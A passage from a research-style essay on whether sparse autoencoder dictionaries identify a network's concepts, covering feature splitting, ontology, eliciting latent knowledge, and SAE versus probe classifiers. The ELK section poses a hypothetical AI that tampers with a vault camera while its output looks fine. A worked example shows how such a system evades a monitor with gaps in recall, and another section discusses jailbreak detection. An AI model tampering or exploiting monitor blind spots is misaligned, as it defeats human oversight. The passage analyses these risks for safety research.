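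The stability score appears to depend largely on how many latents are active. By a rough calculation, random directions with 50 active latents would score about 37 in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 48 in Qwen3.5 9B, which has 4,096. The trained TopK dictionaries with 50 active latents scored 39 and 51. To reach 99.78 in Gemma 2 2B, random directions would need about eight or fewer active latents on almost every input. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that the code is very sparse.

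A code can be very sparse and still accurate if the dictionary memorises the data, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues warned about. A dictionary with a separate latent for every training activation has perfect fidelity and, since $K = 1$, perfect stability unless two activations lie along the same line. Perfect scores on both measures therefore do not identify a single dictionary.

This is a practical concern because Hu and colleagues trained the text dictionaries on about 300,000 activations per layer, or only about 1.4 per latent. Results on held-out activations would help show how much the dictionaries had memorised.

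Hu and colleagues also found that latents in more stable dictionaries had more consistent meanings (rank correlation 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, data and design). They scored each latent's consistency by taking up to ten examples on which it fired and finding the largest share that fitted one meaning. The correlation is encouraging, but a latent that fires on only one example automatically gets a perfect score, so the measure favours very sparse dictionaries.

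### Recovering a known dictionary

Even if only one dictionary fits the assumptions, training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda. The experiment was meant to map when an SAE recovers the features in artificial data and when it merges a parent feature with its child. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on about 3% of inputs, except that in some settings a child feature could occur only with its parent.

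Plascencia trained 200 standard SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, in ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of nested features. None recovered all the features, which required a latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 to each one, and none merged a pair. The SAEs learned directions that only partly matched the features. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, and the share of latents active was 10 to 28 times too high. By a simple calculation, the reconstruction error was still only about 0.1% of the signal or less.

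In the setting with the highest median cosine, doubling the number of updates raised it only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then ran all 165 planned settings with a faster and more common training procedure. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered all the features or merged a pair, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all 256 features. Larger dictionaries did better, but even with 512 latents the SAEs matched less than 5% of the features on average.

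For exact data, the sparse codes for the true dictionary were almost certainly unique. Random directions in 64 dimensions meet the spark condition for up to 32 active features, and inputs without nesting had about eight. The coherence condition gives a stronger guarantee, but it does not apply here because, by the Welch bound, the condition cannot hold for more than five active features.

Plascencia's experiment shows that nearly perfect reconstruction is no evidence that an SAE has found the right features. It does not give a failure rate for SAEs in general, because it used one set of feature directions and the oldest SAE design, and eight active features is a lot for 64 dimensions. Chen and colleagues succeeded with the same number of features in only 48 dimensions, but with three active at a time, a different training method and 2,048 latents.

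### Can a criterion choose the dictionary size?

Hu and colleagues offer one rule for choosing dictionary size. To compare atoms with human semantic units, they used the smallest dictionary they could find with both scores above 99, which had about 147,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 143,000 for two larger models. But the threshold of 99 is a choice, and the activations at each layer came from only about 123,000 words and phrases, so each word or phrase could have had its own latent.

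Choosing the smallest dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly has problems too. In the coloured-shapes example, this rule would select the five latents with circle as the default. In the earlier splitting example with three sub-cases, it would select three latents, one for each sub-case, instead of the four that match how the data were made (one for the shared part and three for the specific parts).

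Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that lets a sender communicate the data in the fewest bits. For an SAE, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. A larger dictionary can represent the data with fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits (9 bits for one of 512 latents, 14 bits for one of 16,384). Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue in *Interpretability as Compression* that counting bits this way corrects the bias towards very large and sparse dictionaries, and could therefore prevent unwanted splitting.

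They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Latents for line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole digits or tiny fragments. The result is attractive because the criterion selected an intermediate level that people also recognise. The evidence from language models is less favourable, since description length did not correspond to interpretability in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries.

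The principle also leaves several choices open, including whether to count the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. In the earlier example, objects have four attributes with ten possible values each. Suppose that each direction has 768 numbers and each number takes 8 bits.

| | Separate latents | Compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 40 | 10,000 |
| Bits to name the active latents | 16.5 | 13.3 |
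| Bits for their strengths | 32 | 8 |
| Total per input | 48.5 | 21.3 |
| Bits for the dictionary | 0.25 million | 61 million |

If we ignore the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the compound latents give the shorter description. If we count those bits, the separate latents give the shorter description up to about 2.3 million inputs, and the compound latents do beyond that. The best dictionary size therefore depends on how much data the researcher includes, even though the network is the same. A more efficient code would also change the comparison. For example, using the fact that each object has exactly one value per attribute would reduce the number of bits needed to name the separate latents to 13.3.

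The researcher must also decide how accurate the description has to be. In the example of splitting, a single latent for three sub-cases leaves a squared error of 0.06. That is enough if the description may have a squared error of 0.1, but if the limit is 0.01, the dictionary has to distinguish the sub-cases. Each dictionary can be the shortest description that meets its limit.

The behavior of the network's later layers might determine this last choice. If those layers responded the same way to all three sub-cases, a description that separated the sub-cases would be finer than anything the network uses. Researchers would then have to judge how accurate a description needs to be by its effect on those layers, which standard SAE training does not do.

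## Does a network have a determinate ontology?

If a network's later layers respond differently to two inputs, the network distinguishes them, whatever dictionary a researcher has trained. Some facts about its ontology, the inventory of things and distinctions in terms of which it represents the world, may therefore hold even if no dictionary is the correct one. Discussions of SAEs often run together three claims of very different strength:

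- Non-uniqueness: there is no single correct list of units.
- No preferred level: the network has structure at several levels of detail, and none of them is the right one.
- Indeterminacy: there is no fact about which concepts the network uses.

The coordinates of a town depend on where the mapmaker puts the axes, so no pair of numbers is uniquely correct, but the town is still in a definite place. A company has divisions, teams and employees, and it would be odd to ask which of these is its real structure, but there are facts about who works where. Indeterminacy would be a much bigger discovery, because two people could know everything about a network's computations and still ascribe different concepts to it without either being wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation between human languages is indeterminate in this way.

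### What the findings support

Most of the evidence so far concerns uniqueness. Dictionaries trained with different seeds divide the same region of activation space differently, and the uniqueness theorems need assumptions that language models probably don't meet. The evidence for several levels comes mainly from interventions. In Shafran and colleagues' weekday experiment, for example, both the neurons shared across days and the day-specific ones affected the output. That result also counts against indeterminacy, at least for weekdays, because it shows what GPT-2 does with each group of neurons.

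SAE failures cannot show that a network's ontology is indeterminate, because SAEs also fail on data with a definite set of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE matched only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

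They then made some features much rarer than others, as in language. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet every design explained about 71% of the variance. Someone who had only the BatchTopK results might wrongly conclude that the activations had no definite parts.

Evidence for indeterminacy would have to be a pair of descriptions that attribute different concepts to a network but give the same predictions for every input and every intervention. None of the experiments on splitting, composition or absorption has produced such a pair.

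### A fixed inventory

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" is one version of the view that a network has a fixed inventory. In an August 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised a more ambitious version, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole computation, and a safety team could search it for dangerous entries. Smith accepts that networks represent some things as directions, but he doubts that they represent everything this way.

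Some of his objections concern the entries in the catalogue. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a network has such variables, people could understand them only by understanding the procedure that uses them.

Smith had also studied how small models process relative clauses. He found several latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset often suggested something more specific. A label based on those examples would miss what the latents do in this computation. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, Smith concludes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

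Smith's main argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of the system stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price. It represents something tacitly if its behaviour reflects that thing but no part stands for it. His example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose one move over another because a search through many later positions gave that move a higher expected value. The program records the decision, but there may be no part of it that represents the reasons.

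Smith adds a regress argument. Suppose we explain how someone finds a legal chess move by saying that they consult a board in their mind. They still have to find a legal move on that board, which is the same problem. To avoid an endless series of inner boards, something must eventually respond correctly without consulting a representation. Similarly, if we learn that a network has an Arabic feature, we know where the network stores the result of recognising Arabic, but not how it recognises Arabic.

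In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which each direction has its own meaning. He finds it more defensible to claim only that directions are the network's main internal format, without saying what they mean, though he is sceptical of that too.

The regress argument is convincing against the idea that a direction has a meaning by itself. It is weaker against an inventory of directions that get their meaning from what activates them and what later layers do with them, since those layers only have to respond to the directions. The argument from tacit representation challenges whether such an inventory is complete, because a network could have a definite list of directions and still contain knowledge that is not on it. But this doesn't support indeterminacy either.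 Whether a chess program follows the rule for moving knights is a matter of fact, even if no part of the program states the rule.

The predictions of the fixed-inventory view have had mixed success. If an SAE could find the complete inventory, we might expect its results to change visibly once the dictionary was large enough. Smith knows of no such change, even in toy models. But Peng et al. and Gerasimov et al. found that many latents persist in larger dictionaries or reappear across seeds. This fits a partial inventory, in which some units are stable and other regions can be divided in many ways.

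### A tool for a task

Another response is to choose a dictionary because it is useful for a particular task, without asking whether it is the correct one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a recent version of this pragmatic view from Nanda and colleagues (2025). On this view, researchers should pick measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results. If a latent helps to detect deception, for example, they need not care whether it is a real unit.

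Statisticians had a similar debate about factor analysis, which uses a few underlying factors to explain the correlations between many measurements, such as test scores. Rotating the factors gives an equally good fit, much as rotating the latents around a circle leaves the error unchanged. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name factors and then treat them as real things beyond the measurements. Everitt still thought such variables could be extremely helpful to a scientist with a theory to test.

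How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest the minimum that three tasks require:

- Binary classification works with any invertible linear mixture of the underlying variables, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing.
- Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, may need only the right subspace for a concept.
- Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

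How the latents divide the weekday plane therefore matters to a researcher who wants to change what the model has learned about Tuesday, but not to one who only wants to detect weekdays.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside that task. They cite evidence that classifiers built on SAE latents fail when the data changes. The pragmatist can reasonably respond by testing on more varied data, but whether a tool keeps working still depends on facts about the network. The pragmatic view is good advice for choosing a dictionary, but it doesn't settle the question of indeterminacy, because a tool can be useful whether or not its parts correspond to anything.

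### What later computation uses

On the functional view, a distinction belongs to a network's ontology if later computation uses it. Ordinary SAE training has no such standard. In the earlier example with three sub-cases, splitting lowered the loss whether or not the network later used the distinctions between them.

Suppose that each sub-case makes a different word likely, with probability 0.8, and gives the other two words 0.1 each. Suppose also that a merged latent leads the network to predict the average, one third for each word. A standard measure of the damage is the KL divergence,

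$$\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where $P$ is the original prediction and $Q$ the prediction from the reconstruction. Here it is $0.8\ln 2.4 + 0.2\ln 0.3 \approx 0.46$. If the original probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 instead, the divergence would be only 0.0001. The activations, and so the squared error, could be identical in both cases, but only in the first does the network make much use of the distinction.

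Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on this kind of measure. They kept GPT-2 small's weights fixed, replaced its activations at one layer with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model, and penalised the KL divergence from its original predictions. A second version also penalised differences between the original and new activations in all later layers. Both versions kept an L1 penalty. The table compares three dictionaries that each started with 46,080 latents and affected the model's predictions by similar amounts.

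| What training preserves | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The last dictionary preserved predictions slightly better than the standard one, with about half as many active latents and 42% fewer live ones. Its directions were a little less clustered, and automatic explanations of its latents were at least as good. Many of the standard dictionary's latents therefore seem to mark distinctions that matter little to GPT-2's predictions. The number of live latents is only a rough guide, though, because Braun and colleagues could also reduce it by raising the learning rate.

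Training a dictionary to preserve only the model's final predictions does not yield a unique result. Dictionaries trained this way differed greatly between random seeds, and the activations they produced in later layers were far from the originals. The model could reach nearly the same predictions through different intermediate activations. When training also preserved later activations, dictionaries from different seeds resembled each other again. But Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this extra term rewards reproducing everything in the later layers, including parts that may not affect the output.

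Intervening on a single component gives similarly limited evidence. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests. This shows that those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they are part of the only mechanism for refusal, or that the mechanism works the same way on new kinds of prompts. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported, often because of words like "encodes".

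What researchers can find out also depends on which tests they can run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell from that data which of the two a direction represents. They may be able to tell by using inputs where one changes without the other.

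The functional view allows limited indeterminacy here, because several concepts fit the evidence equally well until inputs that distinguish them are available. But many questions already have clear answers. For example, Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma uses the "starts with S" component of the latent for "short". Applying the view also requires someone to decide how small an effect to ignore, because almost any change to an activation alters the output slightly.

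### Does the structure come from the data?

A dictionary might reflect patterns in the training text rather than anything the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on its activations. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens. Others, which the researchers could not interpret, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

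Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on both versions, and scored automatic explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

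Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions in small models, which is compatible with the result from the one-layer model. They also used entropy to measure how many different tokens each latent responds to. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones, as we would expect if later layers of trained models represent more abstract things. Heap and colleagues stress that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

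Language itself may explain why random networks give interpretable latents. Most words and topics are rare, so the input to a network may already be a sparse sum of directions, $\sum_i z_i d_i$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i),$$

which has new directions but the same sparse values $z_i$. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that it did nothing to create. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

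Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In some SAEs, they fixed the encoder weights or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In others, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automatic explanations (0.87 vs. 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing the model's answers (0.73 vs. 0.72).

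The limit of 0.8 is looser than it seems, since it allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to change. Good scores on these tests don't show that a latent is one of the network's own units. Even a successful edit may show only that the researcher found a combination of directions that has the intended effect.

The evidence is better for individual latents whose effect on the output matches what they respond to, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent. Patterns in the input alone cannot explain such a match.

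### Abstractions that the world supplies

If some of the structure does come from the data, the world itself may favour certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that it contains natural abstractions, which very different minds will tend to discover. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition for this. Their "latents" are hidden variables in a probabilistic model, not SAE units. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

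- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions have the same temperature, so we can learn it from either one. Once we know it, observing the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in the other.

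Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, any variable that mediates between the observations for the other agent determines it. A mediating variable captures everything the observations have in common, and that includes the natural latent. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

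They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. The second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as the hidden variable, since either satisfies mediation. A variable guaranteed to follow from whatever the second agent uses must therefore follow from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

An example, not from the paper, illustrates how this can select a level of detail. Two photographs show the same animal in unrelated poses. The animal belongs to one of four equally common breeds, two of dogs and two of cats.

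- If both photographs are clear enough to show the breed, the breed is the natural latent. Species fails mediation, because the photographs still share one bit of information about the breed.
- If both are so blurred that only the species is visible, species is the natural latent. Breed fails redundancy.
- If only one is clear, species is again the natural latent, because it is all that the photographs have in common.

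The right level therefore depends on what the observations reveal and how we divide them up. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on this division, and they note that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. A language model is trained on many kinds of evidence about dogs, from passing mentions to breeding manuals, so dividing it differently could change the right level. Their theorems also concern what information a variable carries, not whether a network stores it along one direction, where an SAE could find it.

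The evidence for convergence is suggestive. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) says that networks with different architectures should develop similar representations if they discover real patterns. Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Huh and colleagues (2024) that found such similarities. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two one-layer transformers with different seeds. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both transformers had the same design and training data, the conditions under which agreement is most likely.

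There is also evidence that models differ in their categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from two early language models without choosing the categories in advance. It found categories for people in one model and for dates in the other, although both models distinguished small numbers from large ones. The researchers caution that the categories may depend on the extraction method and on how each model divides text into tokens.

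Similarity between models is also weak evidence that a network has a unique list of units. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs are close together in each network's activations. Rotating all the activations leaves these distances unchanged, so two networks can match perfectly on this measure even if they have no directions in common.

### Several real patterns at once

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a reason to think that units can be real without being unique. He considers images of 900 dots that show five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows some description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

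With an efficient code, the exceptions take about $900\,H(q)$ bits, where $q$ is the share of flipped dots and

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Specifying which dots are flipped takes about 73 bits when 1% are flipped and 730 when 25% are. Both are less than the 900 bits needed to list every dot, so the bars are a real pattern even with heavy noise. At 50%, specifying the flipped dots also takes 900 bits, and the pattern is gone. The same image may have other descriptions shorter than 900 bits, and each of those also describes a real pattern.

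The same reasoning applies to dictionaries. One latent for three sub-cases is a simple pattern with more noise, and three latents are a more detailed pattern with less noise. If both give shorter descriptions than listing every activation, both are real. Dennett's criterion still excludes some splits, such as dividing up the round clouds of points in Makelov and colleagues' experiment. Those clouds had no inner structure, so naming the piece a point falls in takes at least as many bits as it saves in describing the point's position.

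Some philosophers object that there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise, so far too many patterns meet the criterion. Others have tried to make the criterion more precise, including Martínez, who uses a measure based on the shortest program that can produce one thing from another. A further problem is that a pattern in the activations may play no part in the computation.

Dennett contrasts two abstract points. Physicists take a centre of gravity seriously because it helps them describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost is equally well defined but useless. A latent that no later layer responds to is more like the second point. Combining Dennett's criterion with the functional view would admit units at several levels of detail, provided they describe the activations efficiently and affect what the network does.

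*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a similar position on grammar, arguing that linguistic structure can be real even if no dedicated circuit in a brain or network corresponds to it. The paper expresses enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability but doubt that it will clearly identify which algorithms are the real ones.

### A preferred level defined by use

Even if units at several levels are real, one level can be better than the others for a given purpose. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed this for human categories in 1976. They asked people to list the attributes of things at different levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes common to all furniture, many common to all chairs, and hardly any additional ones for kitchen chairs. Rosch and her colleagues called the middle level basic, and it is also the level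 at which people most readily name objects.

An example with invented numbers shows why the middle level can score highest. Suppose a category's score is the number of attributes it lets us predict, minus a penalty for each bit needed to identify it.

| Category | Attributes | Bits | Value at 0.25 per bit | Value at 1 per bit | Value at 3 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −3 |
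| Chair | 9 | 5 | 7.75 | 4 | −6 |
| Kitchen chair | 10 | 7 | 8.25 | 3 | −11 |

"Chair" is the best of the three at any penalty between 0.5 and 2 per bit. A very low penalty favours "kitchen chair", and a very high one favours "furniture". The preferred level therefore depends on the purpose, but it is not arbitrary. It stays the same over a wide range of penalties because the benefit of more detail drops sharply after "chair".

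Researchers could look for a similar drop in networks by measuring how much each additional latent for a topic improves the model's predictions. If weekdays form seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found, the improvement should drop sharply after seven latents. The drop would be good evidence of a preferred level if it appeared at the same number of latents for different tolerances and kinds of text.

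The preferred level can also change with knowledge. One of Rosch and colleagues' participants had been an aircraft mechanic, and he could list many attributes of particular aircraft that the others could not. A language model trained on thousands of repair manuals may represent aircraft at the mechanic's level of detail when it answers a question about an engine fault, but much more coarsely when it processes a story in which a character catches a plane.

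## What this means for translating a model's knowledge into human concepts

People question a network in human concepts, whatever level of detail the network itself uses. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this gap into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They wanted a way to train an AI system to report facts that it uses internally but that people can't observe. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

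### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. To predict that video, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form.

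An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and reads off the answer.
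- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If someone steals a diamond and leaves no visible trace, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues make direct translation precise by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator uses these variables to find the diamond and sets the person's variable to match.

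They call the problem of finding such a correspondence "ontology identification". They accept that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, and they worry most about mismatches where the network's concepts are neither more nor less detailed versions of ours.

### The argument from granularity

Feature splitting and the related effects give a reason to doubt that there is one correct translation. The argument has four steps:

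1. A direct translator matches units of the network's representation with human concepts.
2. Without canonical units, several sets of units describe the activations equally well.
3. Each set supports its own translation, and nothing in the activations favours one of them.
4. If two of these translations answer a question differently, the activations do not determine what the model knows about it.

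The answer then depends on whether the translations really disagree. In the following invented example, some do and some don't. Suppose the diamond can move along a circular rail 20 metres long, half of it inside the vault, and is equally likely to be anywhere on the rail. A dictionary divides the rail into equal stretches, with one latent for each, and reconstructs the diamond's position as the middle of its stretch. The translator labels each latent "inside" or "outside".

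| Dictionary | Average squared error (m²) | Wrong answers to "Is it in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 latents, stretches end at the walls | 2.08 | 0% |
| 8 latents, each stretch halved | 0.52 | 0% |
| 4 latents, rotated by 2.5 metres | 2.08 | 25% |
| 100 latents, rotated by 10 centimetres | 0.003 | 1% |

The dictionary with eight latents is a refinement of the one above it, because each of its stretches lies within one of the original four. A refinement always gives the same answers as the coarser dictionary to questions the coarser one can answer, so splitting alone is harmless for these questions. For example, a single dog latent and a complete list of breed latents are equally good for telling whether a text is about dogs.

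The rotated dictionary with four latents reconstructs position as accurately as the original dictionary does, but two of its latents straddle a wall. Any label the translator gives either one is wrong half the time it fires. With 100 latents, some still straddle the walls, but the labels are wrong only in a narrow band on either side.

Exceptions in what a general latent covers are more serious. Suppose that a general latent for "diamond in the vault" stays off whenever a narrower latent for "diamond in its display case" fires. As with the absorption of "short", the reconstruction can still be perfect. But a translator that uses only the general latent will wrongly indicate that the diamond is missing whenever the narrower latent fires. Adding detail elsewhere in the dictionary does not reduce this error.

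### What a concept costs in latents

A translator can avoid these errors by treating a human concept as a union of latents, but must then find and check every latent in the union. This quickly gets harder as the number of latents grows. In the following illustration, the concept applies to 1% of inputs. A researcher has a 95% chance of finding each latent that belongs to it, and each latent fires by mistake on 0.1% of the other inputs, with no two latents making a mistake on the same input.

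| Latents in the union | Chance of finding them all | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Precision if the union is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 60% | 99 | 50% |
| 50 | 8% | 495 | 17% |

Using a separate latent for each case is therefore a poor way to detect a rare concept, even if each latent is good on its own. The researcher also has to repeat the work for every dictionary of a different size or from a different training run. Automatic explanations reduce the effort of searching, but they can hide exceptions.

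Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for these concepts in the latents of two small language models. Most latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier for a concept generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy stopped improving. These were simple grammatical and topical concepts in artificial sentences, and a concept such as deception could well need more latents.

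Finding latents that track a concept does not guarantee control over it. When Mueller and colleagues amplified the best latent for one concept, they often changed other concepts in the model's output too.

### A monitor with 80% recall

Suppose the vault's operators monitor only one general latent, labelled "camera tampering". Of 1,000 candidate plans, 50 tamper with the camera. The latent fires on 40 of these and on none of the other 950 plans, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 100%. The ten plans it misses all replay old footage, and a narrower latent for replayed footage fires on them instead.

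Rejecting the flagged plans reduces the share that involve tampering from 5% to about 1%. That would be useful protection if the system picked a plan at random, but it searches for the plan with the best-looking video. If replayed footage looks perfect, the system will pick one of the ten tampering plans the monitor missed, so the monitor won't have prevented the tampering. Repeating the check doesn't help, because every check misses the same ten plans. If misses were independent, three checks would let through only 0.8% of tampering plans.

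To discover the gap, the operators need to test the latent on known cases of tampering. Ten random cases would include at least one replay 89% of the time. If replays made up only 2% of tampering, ten cases would include one just 18% of the time, and the operators would need about 150 cases for a 95% chance. Once they know about replays, they can restore full recall by monitoring both latents, but they could still miss kinds of tampering that nobody thought to test.

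### Dictionaries against probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with linear probes on a real monitoring task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on one collection of requests and tested them on others. The test requests included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one that only asked for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

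- A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- No single latent could fit even the training data.
- A classifier using about 20 latents did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

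Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the probe combines many others, or that the model may represent it but the SAE failed to learn it. They gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although SAEs had helped them find misleading formatting differences in their data.

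In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 113 classification tasks. For each task, they selected the SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding this method to a set of ordinary ones improved results when they used validation data to choose the method in each case. On average, it did not help with plentiful data, scarce data or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, the SAE classifiers did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

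Dictionary size made relatively little difference across a range from about 16,000 latents to a million, so a better choice of size probably would not have closed the gap. Using 128 latents worked better than using 16.

A latent's boundary can differ from that of a human concept. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at distinguishing English sentences with the phrase from those without it. The score is the chance that a sentence with the phrase ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" omits this limit. Gemma may still represent the shared meaning, perhaps through other latents, so the limit applies to this latent and not necessarily to the model's ontology.

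Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, objects that recent comparisons mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data. The objection is only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels and test data that differed from the training data, and Smith and colleagues built their experiment around unfamiliar requests.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a better objection in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable latents might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether the dictionary is right.

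Another participant in that discussion suggested that the model might have a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", that has a correlation of 0.98 with the human one. If each concept applied to half of all requests, they would differ on only about 1% of them. But a collection of jailbreaks could contain many requests from that 1%, and a classifier built on the model's concept would then fail. To test for this, the commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, rather than human labels. A dictionary that predicted refusals well but human labels badly would be a good guide to the model, even though it would be a poor detector of harm. Translating directly between the model's concept and the human one requires knowing both concepts and how they are related.

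### Grouping latents by hand

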